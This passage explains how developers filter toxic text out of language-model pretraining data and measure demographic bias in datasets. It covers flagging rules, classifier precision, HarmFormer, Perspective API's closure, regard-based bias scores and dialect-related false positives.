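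IBM's rule, which drops a document once the share of flagged sentences passes a limit, is one of several. With a sentence threshold of 0.5 and a limit of 10%, it keeps a document with 3 flagged sentences out of 40 (7.5%) and drops one with 2 out of 10 (20%). Other rules treat the same two documents differently:

| Rule | 3 of 40 flagged | 2 of 10 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the document if over 10% of its sentences are flagged | Keep | Drop |
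| Drop the document if any sentence is flagged | Drop | Drop |
| Delete only the flagged sentences | Keep 37 sentences | Keep 8 sentences |

Soldaini's team deleted individual sentences from Dolma. This keeps the rest of the page, but it can leave a reply without the remark it answers, or a rebuttal without the quotation it disputes.

Counting a document as toxic because of one sentence makes long documents more likely to be wrongly flagged, just as a one-match word list does. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, a harmless 40-sentence document has a 33% chance of being counted as toxic. If the rule instead requires more than 10% of sentences to be flagged, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. Real errors are not independent, since a history of racism might trigger the classifier in paragraph after paragraph, so the second figure is too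 low, but the difference between the rules is still very large.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of large text corpora, counted a document in C4 as toxic if its classifier flagged even one sentence. The classifier counted 5.75% of the documents as toxic, while a list of toxic terms found only 0.01%. The second figure is unsurprising because C4's makers had already removed pages containing words on their own blocklist. The first suggests that their blocklist missed a good deal of toxic text, but some of the 5.75% must be long, harmless documents with one wrongly flagged sentence.

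When a classifier gives several scores, the developer must combine those too. Arnett and colleagues add up Celadon's five category scores for a total between 0 and 15. A total of 7 or more counts as toxic, and 4 to 6 as mildly toxic. A total of 3 counts as harmless unless all 3 points come from one category, in which case the passage counts as mildly toxic. Without that exception, a passage that openly called for hatred of one race but had no other fault would count as harmless. Arnett and colleagues set lenient limits because both Llama and Celadon could be oversensitive, and because the team had little historical text to spare.

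### Why most flagged documents may be harmless

Even a good classifier can flag more harmless documents than toxic ones, because harmless documents are so much more common. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% of them toxic. The classifier's recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
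| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags 28,800 documents, of which 9,000 are toxic, so its precision is 31%. It leaves 1,000 toxic documents behind.

In general, if π is the share of toxic documents, R the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

The same classifier would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the documents are toxic, because precision depends partly on the share of toxic documents. Many developers train and test on sets with far more toxic text than the web, since a random sample would contain too few toxic examples to learn from. Their precision figures are therefore a poor guide to precision on a real corpus. To reach 90% precision in the example above without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive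 rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The filter is useful despite its low precision because it cuts the share of toxic documents from 1% to about 0.1% while removing only 2% of the harmless ones. A developer with plenty of web text can tolerate losing that much at random. The loss is more serious if the errors fall mainly on particular dialects or groups, or if the corpus is small.

People or a slower model can review all 28,800 flagged documents, which are under 3% of the corpus, and restore the harmless ones. This second check won't find the 1,000 toxic documents that the classifier missed.

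### Harmful intent and harmful topic

Many false positives come from pages about a harmful subject, such as a news report on a racist attack or advice on preventing suicide. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate such pages from those that promote harm. Their classifier, HarmFormer, puts each page into one of three classes:

- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with the harm in question.
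- **Topical** pages discuss it neutrally, as in a history of riots.
- **Toxic** pages promote or carry it out, as in a call for violence against a group.

It makes this choice separately for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

The difference between toxic and topical pages matters most for hate. In the team's sample of a million Common Crawl pages, 0.2% were toxic in the hate and violence category and 1.2% were topical. For C4, the figures were 0.3% and 2.8%. A filter that removed every page on the subject would remove six topical pages for each toxic one in Common Crawl, and about nine in C4.

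As with Celadon, a large model supplied the labels. The team wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o and refined it using pages that two experts had labelled. With this prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on the experts' 491 pages. It then labelled three million web pages, and the team trained HarmFormer on about 250,000 of them. HarmFormer is a Longformer, a BERT-type model designed for long texts, and takes up to 1,024 tokens at once. Raising the limit from 512 tokens improved F1 from 0.83 to 0.85.

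These are HarmFormer's scores for detecting toxic pages, with the best-detected kind of harm first:

| Harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Any harm | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

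HarmFormer's overall F1 was 0.85, but its recall for hate was only 0.44, so it missed more than half of the toxic pages in that category. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o itself found only 61% of the hateful pages that the experts had identified, so HarmFormer's recall for hate would probably be lower if measured against the experts' labels. Its precision would probably also be lower on an ordinary web corpus, because the team left out most of the safe pages when they selected the data.

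Most of the false positives were pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. The topical class is a sounder idea than the classifier's performance so far suggests, because it should protect these pages.

Mendu's team compared HarmFormer with Perspective on a public OpenAI set of short texts, 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless. HarmFormer had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.64, while Perspective had a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.82. HarmFormer had the higher F1, 0.73 against 0.66. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a developer who worries more about losing harmless text than about keeping some abuse might prefer Perspective.

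The prompt doesn't transfer well to other models. Its recall on the experts' pages fell from 0.79 to 0.23 with Gemma 2, an open model from Google, so a team needs to retest the prompt before using it with a different model. HarmFormer works only in English.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, launched in 2017, became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. It was free, covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw built it for comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

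Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no direct help with switching to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The remaining 18 were critiques. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for the central role researchers came to give it.

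Jigsaw's toxicity labels did not match its definition. It defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if either part applied. Someone who read only the definition would expect fewer comments to count as toxic.

The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about an 8% chance in a corpus where 1% of texts are toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A developer who submitted whole web pages would have screened little more than their opening paragraphs. Mendu's team avoided this by splitting pages into 500-character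 pieces and using the highest score.

Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without giving users a way to keep the old version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Filtering with the same threshold in different years may therefore remove quite different text.

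Hartmann and colleagues' most serious objection is that developers often used the same tool to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model's output. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, filtering removes that dialect from the training data. The model then produces less of it and gets a better toxicity score. Developers can avoid this by evaluating the model with a different classifier or human reviewers.

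Their review concentrates on Perspective's failures, as they acknowledge, and those are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than most competitors do. The alternatives have problems of their own:

| Alternative | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model that anyone can run | Learned from Jigsaw's data, covers seven languages, scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
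| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with 13 categories | The categories are fixed, and the model behind the service can change |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that apply a policy written by the user | Results depend on the wording of the policy |

No single tool replaces Perspective. Website operators are turning to general-purpose language models, which users recommend to each other in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for forum software. These models work for a stream of comments but are usually too expensive for a pretraining corpus. A small open classifier, such as IBM's or one trained on a large model's labels, is more practical for training data. The developer can store the exact version with the dataset and run it again years later, which was never possible with Perspective.

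Hartmann's team recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects, and human labels for evaluation where possible. They have also archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can compare new classifiers with those scores after the service closes. The archive holds identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

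## Measuring demographic bias in a dataset

Demographic bias is a property of the whole dataset, so measuring it requires comparing groups across many sentences. Udagawa and colleagues give the example of news reports about people "protesting racist white police officers". Each report is unobjectionable, but if a corpus contains thousands of them and little else that mentions white people, a model may learn to associate "white" with "racist".

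Not every association between a group and a word is a bias, however. Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a model trained only on patterns of words cannot distinguish between patterns that follow from meaning, acceptable generalisations and unacceptable ones. "Widow" often appears with "she" because of what the word means, and "nurse" does partly because most nurses are women. If the name of an ethnic group often appears with "criminal", the reason may be prejudice. All three look alike in a table of word counts, so people have to decide whether a measured difference is a problem.

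### Counting mentions

The simplest measure is how often a dataset mentions each group. An auditor lists words for each group, counts them and divides by the length of the corpus. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this for two corpora. BabyLM has 100 million words, including speech to children, children's books and Wikipedia. The other is a reconstruction of the Wikipedia pages and books behind BERT. These are the shares of each corpus that the listed words make up:

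| Words for | BabyLM | BERT corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Women | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| White people | 0.049% | 0.067% |
| Black people | 0.035% | 0.062% |
| Asian people | 0.014% | 0.034% |
| Christians | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Muslims | 0.007% | 0.028% |
| Jews | 0.008% | 0.007% |

Male words are twice as common as female words in BabyLM and 1.4 times as common in the BERT corpus. The figures for race are harder to interpret because they cover only text that names a person's race. Writers often don't mention race when they assume readers will take the person to be white, so the figures probably understate how much of the text is about white people.

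The result also depends on the word list. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, counted gendered words in the 2.1 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open model. They found 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. Their lists include "miss" and "pop", which often have nothing to do with gender, and leave out compounds such as "fireman" and "businesswoman". A different list could noticeably change a surplus this small.

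### Word association

Word counts do not show what a dataset associates with each group. In the same fine-tuning data, Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier to label each person with a named occupation as male, female or of unstated gender. Most occupations were labeled male more often than female, even though female words were more common overall. Both can be true because words such as "mother", "wife" and "daughter" add to the female count without naming an occupation.

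In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly 220 occupations were associated with gender in the Dolma dataset. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that named it. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

To summarise such results, they used the total variation distance, which measures how far the observed shares are from a chosen reference. For two groups it is

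distance = ½ × (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the observed shares, and r₁ and r₂ are the reference shares. If 80% of the gendered words near "engineer" are male and the reference is an equal split, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. The average for Dolma was 0.25, the same as for a 75–25 split. Construction and mining jobs scored 0.37, computing and mathematics 0.32, and healthcare support 0.01.

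The distance has no sign, so an auditor needs to see the shares too. "Homemaker" scores about 0.35, close to the figure for construction, but is skewed in the opposite direction. Counting nearby words also causes errors that a classifier might avoid. For example, "The mechanic phoned his wife" adds one male word and one female word to the counts, although the mechanic is a man.

Udagawa's team used a measure that works for any word and any number of groups:

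frequency ratio = p(w|a) / average of p(w|a) over all groups

Here p(w|a) is the probability that a sentence mentioning group a also contains the word w. Suppose "criminal" occurs in 3% of sentences about group A, 1% of those about B and 0.5% of those about C. Dividing each rate by the average of 1.5% gives scores of 2.0 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C. A score above 1 means the word is more common in sentences about that group than the average across groups.

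The score depends on which groups are compared. Without group C, the average would be 2% and A would score only 1.5, even though the sentences about A would be the same. The highest possible score equals the number of groups, so a word that occurs with only one of seven groups scores 7. Scores for seven racial groups are therefore not on the same scale as scores for 53 nationalities.

The frequency ratio also finds many associations that have little to do with stereotypes. When Udagawa and colleagues applied it to Common Crawl, the top words for "Arab" included "Palestinian", "Israeli" and "Syrian". "Supremacist" ranked high for "white", but the ratio alone could not show whether the sentences portrayed white people negatively.

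### Regard

Regard is whether a sentence portrays a named group positively, neutrally or negatively, while sentiment is the emotional tone of the words. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives the example "The man worked as a pimp". Sentiment tools often rate it neutral, but a regard classifier rates it negative because of the stigma attached to the job. Conversely, a sentence about Muslim volunteers who comforted the victims of a bombing contains grim words but portrays the volunteers well.

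Dodge and colleagues measured sentiment in C4 to look for the source of a model's bias in favour of "Jewish" and against "Arab". Their method scored the words that appeared with each ethnicity, so it could have counted the sentence about the volunteers against them.

IBM's pipeline, which Udagawa's team built, measures regard in three steps.

The pipeline searches for 97 keywords in 10 classes. Nationality accounts for 63 of them. The other classes are race or ethnicity, religion, disability, gender and sexuality, economic status, place of residence, physical traits, diet and fertility. The researchers took the classes from the diversity policies of several international companies. They drew candidate keywords from language models and existing resources, and people made the final selection.

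Many keywords can also describe things other than people. "Blind" can describe a date, "Asian" a cuisine and "poor" a review. The researchers wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person who is autistic". A classifier takes the sentence, the keyword and the definition as input and predicts whether the keyword refers to such a person. To build it, the researchers used Mixtral-8x22B, an open large language model, to label 1,000 Common Crawl sentences for each keyword, then trained a small RoBERTa model on those labels.

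Agreement between the small model and Mixtral, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged about 0.59. For a few keywords that people also labelled, agreement among people and between people and models ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The small model therefore disagrees with people about as often as people disagree with one another, though many sentences remain disputed. "Collar" was among the top words for "white", which suggests that some uses of "white-collar" were not filtered out.

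**Classifying regard.** An earlier regard classifier was trained only on simple templates, such as "XYZ was regarded as", and did not suit ordinary web text. The researchers therefore had a smaller Mixtral model label 50,000 sentences for each keyword and trained another RoBERTa model on the labels. Its micro-averaged F1, which pools all sentences, was 0.91. Its macro-averaged F1, which weights rare and common categories equally, was 0.82, so the classifier probably does worse on rarer categories.

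Some of the labels are debatable. Mixtral and the small classifier both rated "Although she was overweight, he still loved every part of her" as positive towards the woman. A reader could equally say that "although" implies her weight is a defect.

### Combining frequency and regard

Udagawa and colleagues combine the two kinds of information by taking the smaller of two ratios:

score = min [ p(w|a) / average of p(w|a) over groups , p(r|w,a) / average of p(r|w,a) over regard labels ]

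The left-hand ratio is the frequency ratio, and the right-hand one is the regard ratio. In the regard ratio, r is a regard label, such as negative, and p(r|w,a) is the share of sentences with that label among those that contain both the word and the group. The shares for positive, neutral and negative add up to 1, so their average is one third, and the regard ratio is therefore three times the share.

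In the example with "criminal", group A had a frequency ratio of 2.0. If 60% of the sentences that mention both A and "criminal" are negative towards A, the regard ratio is 0.6 / (1/3), or 1.8. The combined score is the smaller of 2.0 and 1.8, which is 1.8. Other shares give different results:

| Share of sentences negative towards A | Frequency ratio | Regard ratio | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
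| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Because the score is the smaller of the two ratios, a word scores high only if it has both a high frequency ratio and a high share of negative sentences. Multiplying the ratios would not ensure this. Suppose a word has a frequency ratio of 6 but is negative in only 10% of sentences, which gives it a negativity ratio of 0.3. Its score would be 0.3 under the minimum rule, but multiplying would raise it to 1.8, the same score "criminal" gets under the minimum rule.

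One weakness of the formula is that it compares the negative share with one third, regardless of the corpus's usual negative share. Suppose 5% of all sentences about a group are negative, but 30% of the sentences about the group that contain "criminal" are negative. Sentences with the word are six times as likely to be negative as the group's sentences overall, yet the word's regard ratio is only 0.9. The score is more useful for ranking words than for deciding whether a particular association is biased.

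### What IBM's researchers found in Common Crawl

Udagawa's team sampled over three million English documents from Common Crawl and analysed up to 100,000 sentences for each keyword. Adding regard changed which words ranked highest:

| Group | Among the top words by frequency ratio | Among the top words with negative regard |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | Palestinian, Israeli, Syrian | terrorist, assaults, bomb |
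| Black | BIPOC, Starbucks, unarmed | fatally, cops, shot |
| White | supremacist, collar, privileged | supremacist, racists, mob |

The words in the last column are closer to what most people would call a stereotype, but they still need interpretation. "Fatally", "cops" and "shot" probably come largely from reports of police killings in which Black people are the victims. A classifier can mislabel a report of a terrible event as a negative portrayal of the person who suffered it, so a developer who later thins out the negative sentences may remove reports of injustice.

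The keywords also affect the finding that over 20% of the sentences about white people were negative. The pipeline detects only sentences that call someone white, and writers may do that most often when the subject is racism. The figure does not cover the far larger number of sentences about white people that don't mention their race.

To test the method, the team compared its results for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, a dataset of known stereotypes. In the top 50 words, the combined score found roughly two to four times as many of the listed stereotypes as the frequency ratio did, and it found more at every other cutoff too. But the top 500 words for each nationality contained fewer than half of the listed stereotypes, whether positive or negative.

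The choice of vocabulary may explain some of the misses. The researchers took the 20,000 words that appeared most often with each group and kept only those on every group's list. This removes obscure words, but also any insult that people use almost exclusively about one group. A word list or a toxicity classifier would have to catch those insults.

### Measures for labelled data

Fine-tuning data often has labels, such as whether a recruiter accepted an applicant. Google Cloud's *Data bias metrics for Agent Platform* uses an invented set of 300 college applications to explain two measures for such data. In this set, 60 of the 200 applicants from California and 20 of the 100 from Florida were successful.

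Group imbalance compares the number of examples from each group:

(n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = (200 − 100) / 300 = 0.33

The difference in positive-label rates compares the shares with the favourable label:

60/200 − 20/100 = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

Both measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the groups are equal. According to Amazon Web Services' *Class Imbalance (CI)*, models tend to fit the larger group at the expense of the smaller one, so they may make more mistakes about the smaller group. If there is a gap in the labels, a model trained to imitate past decisions is likely to repeat it.

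A gap does not prove that anyone treated the groups unfairly. Suppose the applicants in Google's example had chosen between two courses:

| | Accepted from California | Accepted from Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Less selective course | 48 of 120 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| More selective course | 12 of 80 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Both courses | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Each course accepts the same share of both groups. The overall gap appears because most applicants from Florida chose the more selective course. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites admissions at Berkeley as a real case of this effect, known as Simpson's paradox. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but women applied more to departments with low acceptance rates.

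Amazon's tool therefore includes a measure called conditional demographic disparity. For each course, it subtracts a group's share of the acceptances from its share of the rejections, then averages the results, weighted by the number of applicants. Florida accounts for 36% of all rejections and 25% of all acceptances, a disparity of 0.11, but the disparity within each course is 0. However, controlling for the wrong variable can hide a real bias. If a company steered women into badly paid jobs, comparing pay within each job title would not reveal it.

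Amazon Web Services' *Pre-training Bias Metrics* says that Clarify is now closed to new customers. The formulas for its metrics are simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet if the data records each person's group and has a clearly favourable label. Conversations used to fine-tune a chatbot often lack both.

Preference data has a usable label because it pairs accepted answers with rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues compared the balance of gendered words in the accepted and rejected answers of one such dataset, UltraFeedback. Both groups leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones.

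### Choosing what to compare with

All these measures compare the data with some reference, even when the formula does not make the choice obvious. The frequency ratio uses the average of the groups, and the difference in positive-label rates treats equal rates as the neutral point. A different reference can reverse the result. Suppose 30% of the gendered words near "engineer" are female, and women hold 15% of engineering jobs:

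| Reference | Expected female share | Result for the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too low |
| Characters in film and television | 25% | 5 points too high |
| Share of the workforce | 15% | 15 points too high |

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) cites content analyses that found about three male characters for every female one in film and television. The paper compares a model's output with both media and population figures to find out which it resembles.

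Equal shares are a simple reference that needs no outside data, but they can hide under-representation. Healthcare support looked like the least biased sector in Dolma, with a score of only 0.01, because the split between male and female words was almost equal. If women held 85% of those jobs, the text would understate their share by about 35 percentage points, and the sector would be among the most biased when measured against actual employment.

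Comparing a dataset with population shares requires choosing a country and year. Thaler's team used US labour statistics because Dolma is mostly English and has a lot of text about Western countries. They found that women's share in Dolma was below their share of the US workforce in most occupations. But English text also comes from other countries, and some of it is a century old, so today's American workforce is only a rough guide to what the dataset should contain. Matching the workforce would also reproduce any discrimination that shaped it. Gadhia and colleagues use the same kind of statistics but say that models need not match them.

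Hiring data can be compared against even narrower standards. Amazon's documentation lists several possible ones, including equal numbers of people hired from each group, equal hiring rates among applicants, and equal hiring rates among qualified applicants. A dataset can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

A dataset can also be compared with historical fact, though this is the hardest reference to express as a number. IBM's pipeline labelled as negative a sentence about cruelty by "the Japanese authorities". An accurate history of the Second World War will contain many such sentences, and more about some nationalities than others. A developer who wanted the data to show equal regard for every nationality would have to omit or dilute true accounts.

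*Dialect vs Demographics* deals with this problem in model output by subtracting the negative-regard score of a related Wikipedia text from that of the model's answer. The same subtraction could work for a dataset, but Wikipedia's slant would then count as neutral. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research that Thaler and colleagues cite.

Some developers avoid choosing a reference. Soldaini and colleagues did not try to change how often Dolma mentions different social groups, and left large-scale corrections to future work. This avoids imposing a doubtful target but accepts whatever balance the sources and filters produced. Developers who publish each group's share along with the final scores at least let others apply a different reference.

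### Missing groups, intersections and authors

A measure covers only the groups on its list. IBM's taxonomy has no keywords for age, marital status or political belief. Its class for gender and sexuality contains "female", "male", "nonbinary", "queer" and "trans", but not "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual". The C4 word list removed pages mentioning those last three terms at the highest rates, so an auditor who used IBM's taxonomy to check that filter would miss its clearest effect. Thaler's and Gadhia's teams counted only men and women.

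Even when a group is listed, its term may match only a small and unusual part of the text about that group. Most sentences about women say "she", "my sister" or a name rather than "female". Sentences that do use "female" are more likely to be police descriptions or official statistics, so the regard measured in them may poorly represent how the corpus portrays women in general.

Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss a gap in how two combine. Suppose a dataset has 100 stories about doctors, 50 about white women and 50 about Black men. Women and men appear equally often, and so do Black and white people, but there are no Black women. Checking combinations would reveal this, but it leaves less data for each check. IBM's seven keywords for race and five for gender and sexuality make 35 pairs, and many would appear together in too few sentences for a reliable estimate. *Datasets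 for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists combinations of characteristics and languages other than English among the main gaps in datasets for testing fairness.

None of these measures shows who wrote the text. A corpus could mention men and women equally often and still consist entirely of men's writing. Web pages rarely record the author's background, and guesses from names or dialect are unreliable.

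van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, tried to widen the range of authors in a Dutch corpus by adding YouTube transcripts. These supply 6.2 billion of its 36 billion Dutch tokens. But the speakers used English or Spanish and a machine translated their words, so the transcripts add different people without adding more varieties of Dutch.

The GPT-NL team chose mostly moderated sources and wrote a risk analysis for each collection, based on its origin and a reading of samples. They did not use demographic bias scores to decide what to include. Someone reading samples can notice a slant that a keyword search would miss, but the resulting risk levels are hard to compare with those of another corpus. The team kept archives that contain a lot of harmful text because of their historical value, and published the risk levels so that other developers could decide for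 themselves.

### Bias in the annotating model

A measure can also add bias. In IBM's pipeline, Mixtral supplied the labels for both classifiers, so any bias in Mixtral's labels can look like bias in the corpus. Suppose 10% of the sentences about each of two groups are truly negative. If the classifier wrongly marks 2% of the other sentences about group A as negative and 8% of those about group B, the measured rates will be 11.8% for A and 17.2% for B, a gap that comes entirely from the classifier.

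The F1 scores would not reveal this error, because the researchers also used Mixtral models to check the test set. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest collecting judgements from a varied set of people or models. The human labels would need to cover every demographic group, because an average over all sentences could hide a high error rate for one group.

An auditor can check a regard classifier with less work by swapping the group named in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they name, such as "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive". The auditor can run the classifier on such pairs and compare the scores. If one version regularly scores as more negative than the other, the auditor should correct the classifier before using it to compare those groups in a corpus.

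## What filters wrongly remove and what they miss

Filters flag harmless text and miss harmful text, often because they react to certain words regardless of what the sentence means. These errors affect some groups more than others, because some groups use those words more often or are mentioned more often in sentences that contain them.

### Annotators who don't know the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied what happens when the people who label a classifier's training examples misread African American English. Jigsaw's Perspective service gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

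The team examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. They then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly applied the most common toxic label:

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

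The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no problem. Both results can hold only if at most about one in eight of the African American English tweets lacked the label "offensive".

The true error rates may be even higher, because these figures treat the crowdworkers' labels as correct. If a crowdworker wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive, flagging it counts as correct. On the other hand, as in the C4 audit, a single word can both mark a text as African American English and get it flagged. The researchers therefore also tested tweets from people who had reported their own race. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American users offensive. This gap is smaller, but measuring it doesn't require guessing anyone's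 dialect.

Newer filters show similar gaps. Ghimire (*How AI Fails*, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave African American English toxicity scores averaging 1.8 times those of standard American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2, an open pretraining corpus. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove pages in African American English than pages in white mainstream English.

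That result is weaker than it looks, because an automatic dialect classifier selected the pages. When native speakers read C4 pages that this classifier scored as at least 90% likely to be African American English, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the pages it selected were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a filter might reasonably remove. The same doubt applies to the dialect figures in the C4 audit, which used the same classifier.

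### Identity words that appear in abuse

Even if every label is correct, a classifier can wrongly learn to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. A lot of abuse targets minorities, so these words appear disproportionately often in comments labelled toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) call this sampling bias in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

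Suppose 40% of the training comments that contain "Muslim" are toxic, compared with 5% of the others. Based on that word alone, a classifier's best estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic would be 0.40 with the word and 0.05 without it. "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread" therefore starts much closer to a threshold of 0.5 than "My tall neighbour bakes bread".

Xu's team tested what such data does to a language model. They applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, all of them based on labelled comments. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

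perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

Perplexity is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. When a toxicity classifier was used to steer the model, perplexity on harmless tweets rose by a factor of 2.1 for white-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority groups. Researchers also tested another steering method at different strengths. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and at high steering strength this ratio rose to almost 400.

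These figures show that relying more heavily on biased labels can make the gap much wider. However, they come from methods that steer a finished model, so they don't measure the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus.

### Reclaimed slurs and quotation

Some groups have adopted slurs once used against them as terms of pride or friendship. The HateCheck test sentences include "We fought hard for queer rights" as well as hateful uses of the same word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four models in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

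Sabadin's team attribute the difference to training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs. Harmless swearing still causes errors in real posts, though, which are messier than test sentences. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, collected 500 harmless but profane posts by real users, and Perspective scored 61% of them above 0.9.

A filter used on pretraining data also has trouble with slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) used a dataset of queer slang to test the classifier that screened the Dolma corpus and HateBERT, a BERT model for detecting abuse. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some other slang scored just as high. Dolma's classifier rated gay men's slang the most toxic, while HateBERT gave its highest scores to bisexual women's slang.

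Filters can also wrongly flag replies that quote or refer to hateful statements in order to condemn them. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, a small version of the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of such replies.

### Hostility without slurs

Sabadin's team also tested whether five open systems could tell hateful sentences without slurs, swear words or explicit insults from harmless ones that merely look hateful. They used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. Each cell below gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of slur-free hate missed:

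| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Polish | 14% / 85% | 41% / 46% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

PolyGuard missed almost no hate in English but flagged 61% of the harmless sentences. The word list found some hate that contained no slurs, largely by matching identity words such as "gay" and "black", but those same words caused many of its false positives. Lengthening the English list reduced misses to 46% but raised false positives to 70%.

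The team compared the systems using AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. PolyGuard reached 0.87 in English, while individual native speakers scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. In Hindi written in Latin script, all three guardrails scored 0.54, so no threshold would make them useful there.

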